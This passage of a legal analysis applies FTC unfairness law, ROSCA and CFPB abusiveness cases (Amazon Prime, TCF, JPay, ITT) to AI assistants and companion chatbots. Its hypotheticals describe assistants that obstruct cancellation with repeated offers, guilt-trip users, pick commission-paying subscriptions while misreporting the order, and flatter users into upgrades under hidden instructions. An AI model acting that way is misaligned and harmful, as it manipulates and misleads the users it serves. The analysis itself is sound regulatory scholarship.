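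But a seller can also use distress to cause an injury that does count. The FTC cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. The pressure was emotional, but it left the customers with a contract to pay for.

Most unfairness cases concern the second part, whether people could reasonably have avoided the injury. The FTC normally expects shoppers to compare products and avoid the bad ones. It acts when a seller creates or "takes advantage of an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". For example, some sellers withhold price information. One company's servicemen took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. Other sellers promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

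The FTC admitted in 1980 that "undue influence" in advertising is difficult to define, and said it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. A provider accused of flattery will quote that sentence and argue that praise is pleasant, that the subscriber could have closed the window, and that nothing about this resembles dismantling a customer's furnace. The enforcer has a better comparison in the cancer patients, who faced no physical barrier but whose desperation the sellers exploited, although few people deciding on a 20-dollar plan are desperate.

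The last step is to weigh the injury against the benefits of the challenged practice and the cost of a remedy. The benefits of the whole product don't count. An assistant may save its users hours every week, but that doesn't justify making them ask four times to cancel. Flattery does have its own benefit because people enjoy it, and a provider could use satisfaction scores to show this.

### Amazon Prime: the way in and the way out

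In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming. Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and its fees brought Amazon $25 billion a year in revenue, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023).

The complaint covered both joining and leaving. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024) describes the alleged designs. During checkout, nonmembers met a page they could not skip. One version had a prominent orange button reading "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" and, to its left, a plain blue link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Clicking the button enrolled the shopper at once, with no confirmation page, even if they never completed the order. The price and the automatic renewal were in small print underneath.

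Cancelling Amazon Prime took six clicks across four pages, which presented fifteen options. Amazon called this process "Iliad". A member first had to find a button marked "End Membership", which only opened a page about how much they had used Prime in the past year. The next page suggested switching to annual billing to save money, and the button that cancelled the membership was at the very bottom of the last page. The only alternative was to contact customer service.

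ITIF (2023), a technology think tank, called the complaint "weak tea" because its main evidence was that joining took two clicks and leaving took six. But cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced the six-click route, according to leaked documents described in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. This suggests that a few screens can change what many customers do. Some of the members who stayed may have been glad to be reminded of their benefits, so the figure doesn't measure how many were harmed.

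The FTC's best evidence came from inside Amazon. Staff called the changes that would stop accidental sign-ups "clarity" improvements, and the FTC alleged that subscriptions fell whenever Amazon made them. In 2020 the Prime team turned the blue link into a "No thanks" button and moved the price out of the terms and conditions. Prime lost subscribers, and two executives had the changes reversed. The episode comes close to an experiment, because sign-ups fell when the wording became clearer, as one would expect if the old wording had confused people.

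The FTC nearly missed some of this material because it had let Amazon propose whose files to search. Amazon named eight of the roughly 500 people who might have had relevant information, and the FTC realised how much was missing only after a press leak in March 2022. Anyone investigating an AI assistant should expect the same problem and ask early for the files of the people who ran the tests.

### What rested on unfairness and what rested on ROSCA

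Only one of the FTC's four counts against Amazon, for charging people without their express informed consent, relied on the unfairness test. The other three relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers online sales where the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as in nearly every monthly subscription. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

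ROSCA is easier to enforce than the unfairness test because the FTC doesn't have to prove a substantial, unavoidable injury. If the company knew or must have known that its conduct was unlawful, a court can also impose a civil penalty for each violation, which was up to $50,120 when the FTC sued.

| Conduct | Legal basis in the complaint | Result before the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Charging people who had not agreed to join | Unfairness, and ROSCA's consent requirement | No ruling against Amazon |
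| Taking billing details before disclosing all terms | ROSCA | The FTC won on 17 September 2025 |
| A complicated cancellation route | ROSCA only | No ruling against Amazon |

When the court refused to dismiss the case in May 2024, it paid close attention to the shopper's situation. Someone who is trying to check out and seems to be getting a free trial as a gift is less likely to study small print than someone who knowingly opens an account. That shopper might think the choice was only about delivery speed, or that the orange button was the only way forward. The same reasoning would help a user who agreed to a paid upgrade during a friendly chat.

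In September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had violated "the plain text of ROSCA" by collecting billing information before it disclosed all of Prime's terms, according to MLex's *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon* (2025). He did not decide whether the cancellation process was simple enough. The parties settled on the fourth day of trial, before the jury could decide that question, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

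Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC said 35 million consumers were affected, so the refunds average about $43 each. Amazon did not admit the allegations. Its spokesperson said the company had "always followed the law", according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) requires Amazon to give shoppers a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". Amazon must also show the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page. Cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and members must be able to cancel through the medium they used to join.

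The order also uses low use as a substitute for proof that someone joined Prime by mistake. People who enrolled through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period afterwards were to get their fees back automatically, up to 51 dollars. An enforcer could apply the same test to people who kept paying for an assistant they had barely opened for months.

The Amazon case is weak authority on obstruction because no court ruled that a tiring cancellation process is unfair under section 5, and the FTC challenged the process only under ROSCA. Anyone who cites the case against an assistant that isn't sold by subscription will have to argue the unfairness test from the beginning.

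### Accidental purchases and a hidden free version

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, settled with the FTC in 2022. The FTC alleged that the game's design had led players, many of them children, to make unintended purchases with a single button press (Dickinson, 2026, *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*). These facts fit the unfairness test well, because a player can press the wrong button without holding a false belief. The unwanted charge is the injury, and players can hardly avoid a purchase they don't know they are making. A confirmation step would delay people who meant to buy by only a second or two.

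The FTC brought a deception claim against Intuit, arguing that the company had played down the free version of its TurboTax software in favour of paid ones. A customer misled in this way presses the button they meant to press, but misunderstands the choices.

The unfairness test works best when a person has not really made a choice, and the deception test works best when a person has chosen because of a false belief. Pressure does not fit neatly under either test, because the person knows the facts and chooses, but does so because refusing has become tiring or unpleasant.

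### The cancellation rule that never arrived

In 2024 the FTC adopted amendments, known as "click-to-cancel", that would have required companies to make ending a subscription no harder than starting one. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated them on 8 July 2025, the month they were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects, according to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026) and Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

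In February 2026 the FTC formally restored the previous version of its Negative Option Rule, as Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) reports. That version dates from 1973 and covers only arrangements such as product-of-the-month clubs, so it does not help someone leaving an AI assistant. In March 2026 the FTC asked the public whether it should try again to update the rule, and it took comments until 13 April. It could now propose a new rule or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). It does not appear to have proposed any text since.

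Case-by-case enforcement continues under section 5 and ROSCA. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comments on Recurring Subscription Rulemaking* counted five new subscription cases and six settlements between January 2025 and the FTC's request for comments. New York City's own rule has required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start since 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

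ROSCA covers an ordinary assistant subscription bought online, because it isn't limited to finance. It is the most useful federal law for a user who wants to cancel.

### How far such designs move choices

The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested mild and aggressive dark patterns on people who were deciding whether to sign up for a dubious service. Dickinson reports that even the mild versions significantly increased sign-ups. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective, and less educated people were more susceptible. The result for mild patterns matters most to an enforcer because aggressive designs provoke complaints, which gives a company that wants to keep its customers good reason to choose mild ones.

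A newer experiment, *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), compared nine kinds of dark pattern. The researchers inserted them into 55 live shopping, travel and other websites, and gave tasks on those sites to 29 people and five AI agents that can operate a browser. Most of the people did not notice the additions. Both the people and the agents avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing wording and misleading visual prominence more than 85 percent of the time.

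The human sample was small, and people doing a researcher's task may care less than people spending their own money. The results still suggest that quiet patterns on web pages work better than emotional ones. They don't show that guilt would be equally weak in conversation, because someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may have a relationship with it that a shopper doesn't have with a checkout button. A pattern can also do harm even if most people avoid it. If one shopper in ten falls for a design, a company with Amazon's traffic will enrol many people by mistake.

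Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment on cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Removing the opt-out button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. An assistant can produce a similar effect by mentioning only one of the available options.

### From screens to conversations

The FTC applied this body of law to chatbots in a 2023 post. It wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair "when it causes people to take actions contrary to their intended goals", and mentioned its cases over financial offers, in-game purchases and attempts to cancel services. It worried that companies would exploit "unearned human trust", since people may believe a chatbot understands them and is on their side. It also warned against steering people into harmful decisions, "deliberately or not".

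The post is guidance for businesses and doesn't change the three-part test. Its idea of intended goals is useful when a user says "cancel my plan", because the goal is clear. It is less useful for the subscriber who asked whether she should keep paying, because she had no settled goal for the assistant to obstruct, and the assistant's flattery helped her form one.

**Repeated offers during cancellation.** A man tells his assistant to cancel his plan. It replies with a summary of everything they have worked on this year. He repeats his request, and it offers a cheaper annual plan. He asks again, and it says it will miss their conversations and suggests a pause. It gives him the cancellation link only after his fourth message. This is a conversational version of Amazon's cancellation process, which also reminded customers of their past use and offered a cheaper plan.

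The Amazon order defines a "save offer" broadly enough to include any "reason to retain an agreement", so a compliment would count, just as a discount would, if it gave the man a reason to stay. ROSCA doesn't ban such offers, but it requires a simple way to stop the charges. Cancellation is probably still simple if he can decline a single offer in a word, but probably not if the assistant makes three in a row after he has clearly told it to cancel. The provider may answer that he could have cancelled in two clicks on the settings page, which is a fair defence if the assistant told him so the first time he asked.

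Web designers call it "confirmshaming" when a button makes users feel guilty for declining, such as "No thanks, I don't want to save money". A companion chatbot does something similar when it answers a goodnight with "You're leaving already?" If the only result is another half hour of chat, an enforcer would struggle to show substantial injury or explain why the user couldn't just close the app.

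The unfairness case is stronger if the guilt leads to purchases, or keeps a teenager awake night after night, which creates a health risk. Even then, the Arthur Murray comparison is imperfect, because those salesmen physically kept people in a room. The FTC's phrase "coercive-like" might cover a product that the provider designed to exploit lonely people's reluctance to leave, but probably not an occasional clingy reply.

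**A default the assistant chooses.** A woman asks her assistant to order printer ink. It picks a monthly subscription because the seller pays a higher commission on subscriptions, and tells her that the ink is on its way. On a website, the subscription would be a preselected box that she could have unticked, but the assistant never showed her the option.

A customer who lets an assistant choose a cartridge has not given express informed consent to a recurring charge, even though the provider can argue that she delegated the choice. ROSCA applies to whoever charges the customer, so the ink seller is the obvious defendant. To act against the provider, an enforcer may have to use unfairness for the unwanted charge or deception for the misleading report. An assistant that treats a vague "sounds good" as an order creates the same problem as Epic's button. The provider could prevent both mistakes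 by having the assistant state the price and renewal terms, then wait for a clear yes.

### Proof when every conversation differs

The court in the Amazon case could examine the checkout page from screenshots attached to the complaint, and everyone shown that version saw the same button. Conversations with an assistant leave no such standard exhibit, because two users who ask to cancel may get different replies, and the same user may get a different reply the next day. Guo and colleagues left nagging out of their experiment because it has no definable interface structure, and most of what an assistant might say to keep a customer also lacks one.

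A provider that stores its assistant's chats has a fuller record for an enforcer to examine than most shops have of their sales staff's conversations. An investigator can also send the same cancellation request a thousand times and count the offers in each reply. If 700 of the 1,000 replies contain three or more offers, the provider can't dismiss a complainant's similar transcript as a rare result.

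Legal scholars disagree about whether existing law is adequate for this. Lauren Willis, quoted by Dickinson, argues that in cases of "machine-created, micro-targeted digital deception", enforcers would face an "impossible burden of proof" if they had to show how a consumer was deceived, or by which materials. If software writes a different appeal for each customer, perhaps nobody at the company knows which appeals worked or why.

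*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Dickinson, 2024) argues that online deception "demands no new substantive law". A con artist once had to spend hours learning a victim's weaknesses, Dickinson writes, and software now does this with almost no effort. He therefore sees the problem as a shortage of enforcement. The FTC can pursue a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of reports of online fraud. Private suits often fail to fill the gap because each customer loses too little to sue, or because the interface varies too much for customers to sue as a group. Dickinson wants the FTC to concentrate on the schemes that private suits can't reach. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends the argument to AI in general and warns that laws written for one technology age badly and tend to protect large incumbents.

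The two positions are closer than they look. Dickinson accepts that companies can deceive by accident. He describes how a company comparing two versions of a screen may pick the one that confuses people, simply because it produces more sign-ups. A provider that trains its assistant to increase renewals could make the same mistake with millions of different messages. An enforcer would then have no single message to put before a court, which is the difficulty Willis describes.

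Evidence of results can overcome much of that difficulty. In the Amazon case, the FTC could point to subscriptions that fell when the page became clearer. An enforcer could compare renewals under two versions of an assistant and ask users what they thought they were agreeing to. That would be evidence of confusion even if nobody could identify the sentence that caused it. Dickinson is probably right that the deception standard can stay as it is, but only if courts accept this kind of statistical proof.

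His argument is less convincing for designs that pressure users. He distinguishes designs that mislead from those that merely annoy, and treats repeated prompts as deceptive when a reasonable user might think an optional step is compulsory. A man who knows that his companion is software, knows what it costs and keeps paying because it sounded hurt has not misunderstood anything, so better enforcement of deception law won't help him. Unfairness law might, but the enforcer would have to show that he could not reasonably have left, and a court may well decide he could.

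## Testing whether a provider profits from confusion or weakness

A man who keeps paying for a companion chatbot because it sounded hurt has a weak unfairness case, since he could have left. Under the abusiveness standard, an enforcer can ask what the provider gained from his reluctance to leave. Almost all the case law on abusiveness comes from finance, so anyone who applies the standard to an AI assistant, as New York's attorney general now can, has to reason from cases about overdrafts, payday loans and prison debit cards.

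### Hiding or crowding out the terms

The CFPB's withdrawn 2023 statement lists fine print, jargon, badly timed disclosures and repeated click-throughs as examples of material interference, the first form of abusiveness. Another example is "overshadowing", or displaying something so prominently that people miss the terms. The bureau would presume interference if a company failed to clearly state the most important terms, such as the price or the limits on what a customer can use.

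An enforcer can prove interference by showing that the company intended to impede understanding, that its conduct would naturally impede it, or that customers in fact understood less because of that conduct.

The case against All American Check Cashing, which cashed cheques and made payday loans, shows what evidence of intent looks like. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Opinion and Order* (2018) summarises allegations that the company put its fee sign under the counter, told employees to keep waiting customers away from the counter, and trained them to deflect questions about fees with irrelevant information and small gifts. The bureau also alleged that employees had to count out the money on top of the receipt, which hid the fee. An assistant's provider may write comparable orders into the hidden instructions it places before each conversation. If those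 instructions tell the assistant to change the subject when a user asks what an upgrade costs, an enforcer would need little further evidence of intent.

TMX Finance's conduct fits the second method, natural consequence. The company made 30-day loans, but its sales staff used a "Payback Guide" that borrowers could mistake for a repayment plan. The guide did not change the loan's terms, and the company did not disclose that renewing the loan each month would substantially affect its cost. A borrower who sees what looks like a longer repayment plan will naturally assume that the loan lasts that long. An assistant could create a similar impression by answering a question about price with a table of daily costs for a plan it sells only by the year.

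This second method is less secure than it looks. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Abusive Policy Statement* (2023), Mogilnicki, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, notes that the bureau cites no case of unintentional interference and describes the TMX sales pitch itself as a way to hide the true cost.

TCF National Bank provides the best evidence of actual effect. Since July 2010, a federal rule has required banks to get a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on debit card and ATM transactions. TCF had estimated that the rule put $182 million of annual revenue at risk, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray on the TCF Bank Enforcement*. It then tested different ways of asking for consent.

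The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) sets out the bureau's allegations. In the tests, 77 percent of customers agreed if staff asked well after handing over the required notice, especially while customers were accepting other account terms, compared with 33 percent otherwise. Branch staff therefore gave new customers the notice early, pushed it aside, and later asked them to initial the overdraft choice right after four items they had to initial to open an account. By mid-2014, about two-thirds of TCF's checking customers had opted in, more than three times the rate at comparable banks.

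TCF argued that it could not have confused anyone, because it had given every new customer an accurate notice. The court refused to dismiss the abusiveness claim, holding that a written notice does not protect a bank by itself and that the whole course of dealing counts. It did dismiss the bureau's separate claims under the overdraft rule, which specifies what banks must tell customers and how they may obtain consent. A company can therefore comply with a detailed disclosure rule and still face an abusiveness claim. If an assistant states the terms correctly in its second message but asks for consent in its fortieth, between two unrelated questions, the earlier statement may not protect the provider.

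Cocheo reported in *CFPB sues TCF for overdraft program* that TCF had promised to "vigorously defend" itself. The bank settled in 2018 for $25 million in restitution and a $5 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Settles with TCF National Bank* (2018). No court decided whether the allegations were true.

The gap between 77 and 33 percent shows that the timing changed what people chose, but it doesn't directly show that they understood less. Some may have been tired of paperwork, so a tester should also ask people what they thought they were agreeing to.

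Critics object most to the third method. Barney Frank, one of the framers of the 2010 act, told a hearing in 2011 that a consumer's failure to understand a product did not in itself make the product abusive. Mogilnicki adds that a company can control its intentions and try to foresee the consequences of its conduct, but cannot guard against confusion it neither wanted nor could have predicted. This objection is reasonable for a printed form but weaker for an assistant, because the confused person is talking to it. If a user writes "so I get my money back if I cancel early?" and the assistant keeps selling a non-refundable plan, the provider has a record of the confusion.

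Flattery rarely hides a term, so it does not fit material interference well. A price in the middle of several paragraphs of praise might count as overshadowed, but the enforcer would have to show that users missed the price. Showing that the praise improved their mood would not be enough.

### Profiting from what a customer doesn't understand

In its first abusiveness case, in 2013, the bureau accused American Debt Settlement Solutions (ADSS) of taking unreasonable advantage of its customers' lack of understanding. ADSS charged people in debt for negotiating with their creditors. It collected fees from customers whose incomes were too low for them to finish the programme, and who did not realise how long a settlement would take or how much they would spend before reaching one. According to Covington's *The CFPB's Enforcement of the Prohibition on Abusive Acts and Practices* (2015), ADSS allegedly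 knew from worksheets completed before enrolment that these customers were unlikely to benefit.

In the 2022 case against Regions Bank, the confusion came from the way the bank processed payments. The bank would authorise a purchase when the customer had enough money in the account, then charge an overdraft fee if the balance had fallen too low by the time the purchase posted. The bureau found that many customers neither understood this process nor expected the fees, which came to at least $141 million.

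The CFPB concludes from the statute's wording that the company need not have caused the customer's misunderstanding, by a false statement or otherwise. It also concludes that the misunderstanding need not be reasonable, and that an enforcer doesn't have to show that any minimum number of customers shared it. This is a large departure from deception law, which protects consumers acting reasonably. The text supports the CFPB on reasonableness, because Congress wrote "reasonable" before "reliance" but not before "understanding" in the same list.

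The bureau has been more cautious in its cases than in its reading of the statute. Mogilnicki points out that its complaints repeatedly describe how the company caused the misunderstanding and why the misunderstanding was reasonable. An enforcer who sued an assistant's provider over a user's foolish mistake that the provider did nothing to encourage would be relying on the statute's wording alone.

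Complaints and testimony can provide direct evidence of a misunderstanding. An enforcer can also infer one from a purchase that makes no sense. Bureau examiners did this with car buyers who had paid for a form of loan protection that could not benefit them because their loans were too small relative to the car's value. The same inference applies if thousands of users buy an add-on that duplicates a feature they already have.

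A general warning may not help the company. The CFPB says that people can know a bad outcome is possible without understanding that it is very likely, or how severe it would be. A user who reads that an assistant "can make mistakes" does not learn that it gets a particular kind of tax question wrong a third of the time.

Users often tell an assistant the kind of thing that ADSS's customers wrote on their worksheets. Suppose a man says his employer has cut his hours and he wants the premium plan so that a human tutor will check his essays. The plan has no human tutor. The assistant replies "Great choice!" and opens the payment page. The assistant never mentioned a tutor, so the deception case depends on whether its reply endorsed his mistake. The abusiveness case is simpler, because he misunderstood what he was buying and the provider took his money. The statute doesn't require knowledge,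 so this case doesn't depend on whether an employee read the chat.

### Whether "what an assistant is" counts as a condition

Many users have a vaguer misunderstanding. They think an assistant looks things up when it is producing likely text, remembers them when it doesn't, or cares about them. The statute covers this confusion only if it concerns a material risk, cost or condition of the product.

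The CFPB defines a condition as any "circumstance, context, or attribute of a product or service, whether express or implicit". Nearly any fact about an assistant fits that definition. A provider would reply that "condition" appears beside "term" in one part of the statute and beside "risks" and "costs" in another, so it should mean something that governs what the customer gets or pays. The bureau's own examples mostly fit the provider's reading. They include how long a customer must wait for a benefit, whether a debt is legally enforceable, and how a bank decides when to charge a fee.

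One of its examples is a case against Access Funding, which bought people's future payments for a discounted lump sum. The bureau alleged that customers did not realise that the man advising them was not giving independent professional advice. If the nature of the adviser counts as a condition, so should the fact that a "financial coach" in an app is software whose provider earns a commission.

The narrower reading still covers misunderstandings about whether an assistant checks its answers, remembers earlier conversations or has a human behind it, because these affect what the user gets for the money. Beliefs about the assistant's feelings are a harder case. A user who thinks his companion is fond of him may be making a mistake that has little to do with the product's terms. But if the provider sells a subscription as the way to "keep her from being lonely", it has made the companion's supposed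 loneliness part of what he is buying, and an enforcer could fairly call that a condition. Even then, a widespread misunderstanding is not a violation unless the provider takes unreasonable advantage of it.

### Customers who can't protect themselves

A customer may understand the deal and still be unable to protect their own interests. The CFPB interprets this inability to include cases where protecting oneself is impractical but not impossible.

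JPay is the clearest example. It had an exclusive contract to supply the prepaid cards on which people leaving prison or jail received their own money, so those people could not choose another company. JPay charged fees on the cards, whereas prisons had previously paid people in cash or by cheque at no charge. In the 2021 case, the bureau treated the entire fee as an unreasonable advantage.

A federal court in Indiana took a similar view of the statute in the bureau's case against ITT Educational Services, a chain of for-profit colleges. The bureau alleged that ITT had guided students into temporary loans they could not repay, then coerced them into worse long-term loans. The judge said a theoretical power to defend one's interests was not enough. According to Reed Smith, a law firm, she read the phrase as referring to "oppressive circumstances" and cited an article that linked it to unconscionability,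 the doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce grossly one-sided contracts.

Unlike JPay's customers, most users of assistants can open a rival product in another tab, so the argument has to rest on how hard it is to leave. The CFPB says that the time, effort, cost or risk of ending a relationship can lock a person in. Suppose a woman has talked to the same AI companion every day for three years, and the provider triples the price. She can't take the conversations or the character anywhere else. The provider is responsible for the lock-in if it could let her export them but refuses in order to keep her paying.

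Attachment without such a barrier is a more doubtful case. In a footnote, the CFPB says that an inability to protect oneself may come from the vulnerabilities of particular people, which could include loneliness. But Mogilnicki observes that the bureau's cases involve people in fairly extreme situations, such as prisoners, students whose colleges withheld their transcripts, and people who could receive a government benefit only through one bank. A judge looking for oppressive circumstances might not find them in a user's attachment to a chatbot. The enforcer would not have to prove substantial injury, which the unfairness test requires, but it would still have to explain why the user couldn't cancel.

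In 2014 the bureau found that Ace Cash Express, a payday lender, had used an "artificial sense of urgency" to push borrowers who could not repay one loan into taking another. An assistant does something similar if it tells an anxious user who is short of money that a discount will vanish when the chat ends. The case is an imperfect precedent for pressure because the bureau charged another company with deception over the same tactic a year later, as Mogilnicki notes.

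### Deciding when an advantage is unreasonable

Every business benefits to some extent from customers who know less than it does. The statute forbids only taking an unreasonable advantage, and it doesn't define "unreasonable". The CFPB cites dictionaries that define "reasonable" as fair, proper or moderate, and suggests several ways to judge whether an advantage is unreasonable.

One test is whether the company would have made the same gain if the customer had understood the product, had somewhere else to go, or had not relied on the company. If not, the gain is a windfall. Another is whether the company profits when its customers fail, as many mortgage lenders did before 2008. The bureau also counts it against a company if the company created the customer's weakness. The bureau doesn't require precise accounting, and says that even a small advantage can be unreasonable.

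Common practice is not in itself a defence. Reed Smith reports that when ITT made a similar argument, the judge wrote that "everyone else is doing it" could not get the claim dismissed.

The advantage doesn't have to be money. The CFPB's list of possible gains includes cost savings and "other operational benefits", and the bureau says that a company can take advantage of someone even if the scheme loses money. This matters for assistants because many users pay nothing. A provider may want free users to stay because long conversations supply training data, because a large user base attracts investors, or because someone who stays this year may subscribe next year. The bureau doesn't mention data, but a company that would otherwise have to buy data saves money by getting it from users. These gains are harder to trace to a user's misunderstanding than a subscription fee is. An enforcer would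 do best to look for the provider's own estimate of what an extra hour of conversation is worth.

### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A provider shows a million free users a message inviting them to upgrade to its most capable model for 20 dollars a month. The message doesn't mention that this model answers only the first 30 questions a day and that the free model answers the rest. Ten percent of users upgrade. The provider also tests a version that explains the limit in one plain sentence, and 7 percent of the users who see it upgrade.

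| Per million users | Original message | Plain message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Monthly revenue | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |

On these figures, misunderstanding accounts for 30 percent of the upgrades and brings in $600,000 a month. The provider will dispute the estimate, perhaps by arguing that the plain message did worse because it was longer, so a careful tester would add a third version of the same length with a harmless extra sentence. If 9 percent upgraded after reading that version, the limit itself would explain only 2 points, or $400,000. The test also needs enough people. With 10,000 in each group, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 0.8 points either way. With 500 in each, it is about 3.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

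If the estimate of $600,000 is right, the provider would not have earned that money from users who understood the limit, so by the bureau's reasoning it is a windfall. Whether the provider also profits from failure depends on its costs. If an active subscriber uses $8 of computing a month and one who has given up uses $1, the provider makes $12 on the first and $19 on the second, so it earns more from the people who found the upgrade useless.

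That incentive alone doesn't make the provider's conduct abusive, because gyms have it too and a flat monthly fee is not abusive in itself. The stronger evidence is that the provider wrote the message, knew from its own test how leaving out the sentence affected sales, and could have added it at no cost except the lost sales. An enforcer should win on those facts. If the limit were 3,000 questions a day, which almost nobody would reach, the misunderstanding would not be material and the enforcer would have no case.

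The calculation can mislead an enforcer who treats the gain as proof of abuse. Suppose the original message had explained the limit and added that the user's ideas "deserve" the best model, and that removing the compliment cut upgrades from 10 to 7 percent. The gain would again be $600,000, but it would measure how well the flattery worked, since users would have understood the risks, costs and conditions. The enforcer would still have to prove one of the circumstances in the statute, which for flattery would most likely be reasonable reliance.

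Refunds are also a problem because nobody knows which 30,000 buyers were misled. Refunding all 100,000 would cost $2 million for each month of fees, more than three times the windfall. Mogilnicki criticizes the TCF case for this reason, since the bureau obtained redress for everyone who had opted in, although by its own evidence many would have done so anyway. He puts their share at 33 percent. On the test figures it would be closer to 43 percent, because 33 of every 77 who agreed would also have agreed under the less effective method. Full refunds are easier to defend if the company has made it impossible to identify the customers who were misled, but an assistant's provider could narrow the group by checking who ever reached the limit.

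### What courts have decided

Judges have ruled on parts of the test, mostly at an early stage, when they must assume that the allegations are true.

| Case | Ruling on abusiveness | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| ADSS | None on a contested claim | Agreed judgment, 2013 |
| ITT | Claims survived a motion to dismiss, 2015 | Agreed judgment, 2019 |
| TMX Finance | None | Consent order, 2016 |
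| TCF | Claim survived a motion to dismiss, 2017 | Settlement, 2018 |
| All American | Vagueness challenge failed, 2018 | Settlement, 2022 |
| JPay | None | Consent order, 2021 |
| Regions Bank | None | Consent order, 2022 |

The most important of these rulings came in ITT's case. The company argued that "abusive" was so vague that punishing anyone for it would violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. The court replied that a law is too vague only if people have to guess what it means, not just because they can imagine hard cases under it. Congress had described the forbidden conduct in the statute, and the debt collection law of 1977 already used the word "abusive" and gave examples. The court concluded that the statute had "at least the minimal level of clarity" that due process demands of non-criminal economic regulation.

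The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi adopted this reasoning when All American made the same argument. The CFPB called the standard uncertain in its 2020 statement but acknowledged that courts had consistently rejected such challenges.

Minimal clarity does little to help a provider tell whether a particular upgrade message is lawful. A provider sued in New York could also try a new version of the argument. Courts demand more precision from laws that restrict speech than from ordinary economic regulation, and an assistant acts largely through speech. The state would reply that a message selling a subscription is commercial, and that it objects to the provider's gain, not to any opinion.

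ITT ran colleges, but its staff advised students on their debts and allegedly completed almost every step of their loan applications. The court also held that this could amount to a financial advisory service, even though finance was not ITT's main business. The bureau could cite this ruling against a general-purpose assistant that helps a user manage debts and fills in the loan forms.

None of these cases went far enough to test the bureau's wider claims. The ITT case ended in a $60 million judgment and a ban on offering student loans, according to the CFPB's *ITT Educational Services, Inc*, but the company had agreed to both. The parties in the All American case settled after six years "without adjudication of any issue of fact or law", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Final Settlement Order* (2022). The owner's penalty was $899,350, but he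 owed the bureau $10,000 because it gave him credit for $889,350 in fines he had already paid to a state regulator, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB lawsuit against All American Check Cashing ends in settlement* (2022) reports.

By March 2024 the CFPB had brought 46 public actions with an abusiveness claim, and 25 of them had ended in an administrative order, an agreed judgment or a settlement (Chopra, 2024, *Enforcing the Post-Financial Crisis Ban on Abusive Conduct*). Rohit Chopra was the bureau's director when it issued the 2023 statement.

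### The argument over the standard's limits

Mogilnicki accuses the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau of citing itself in its 2023 statement on abusiveness. He lists 17 footnotes that rely on the bureau's complaints and 10 that rely on its consent orders, whereas the FTC's deception statement cites dozens of appeals court opinions. He also finds no pattern in the bureau's choice of charges. In September 2022 it called the Regions overdraft fee both unfair and abusive, but that December it accused Wells Fargo of charging the same kind of fee and called it only unfair. He argues that companies can't learn where the boundary lies because the bureau only describes conduct on one side of it.

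Trade associations had made similar complaints for years. When the CFPB asked for comments in 2018, a credit union association wanted more certainty about the rules, and a card issuer said the unclear definition "chills beneficial innovation". The law professor Adam Levitin replied at the bureau's 2019 symposium that there was no evidence of any effect on business practices. The bureau sided with the industry in 2020, saying it would focus on conduct whose harms to consumers outweighed its benefits and would generally not seek penalties from companies that had tried in good faith to comply.

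Suppose most of the 30,000 extra buyers in the invented upgrade example never reached the daily limit and were pleased with the better model. Under the 2020 approach, the bureau might well have left the provider alone, because its customers had gained more than they had lost. Under the 2023 approach, the provider would still have gained $600,000 a month from a misunderstanding, and the amount of harm would mainly affect the remedy.

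Mogilnicki argues that if Congress banned these practices because they harm consumers, enforcers should have to prove harm, which the bureau's complaints usually allege anyway. Chopra replies that Congress added the abusiveness standard partly to get past lenders' defences to unfairness claims, such as the argument that credit benefits even people who may struggle to repay. A cost-benefit test would let those defences back in. The text of the 2010 act better supports Chopra, because the same section requires substantial injury for unfairness but leaves it out of the definition of abusiveness.

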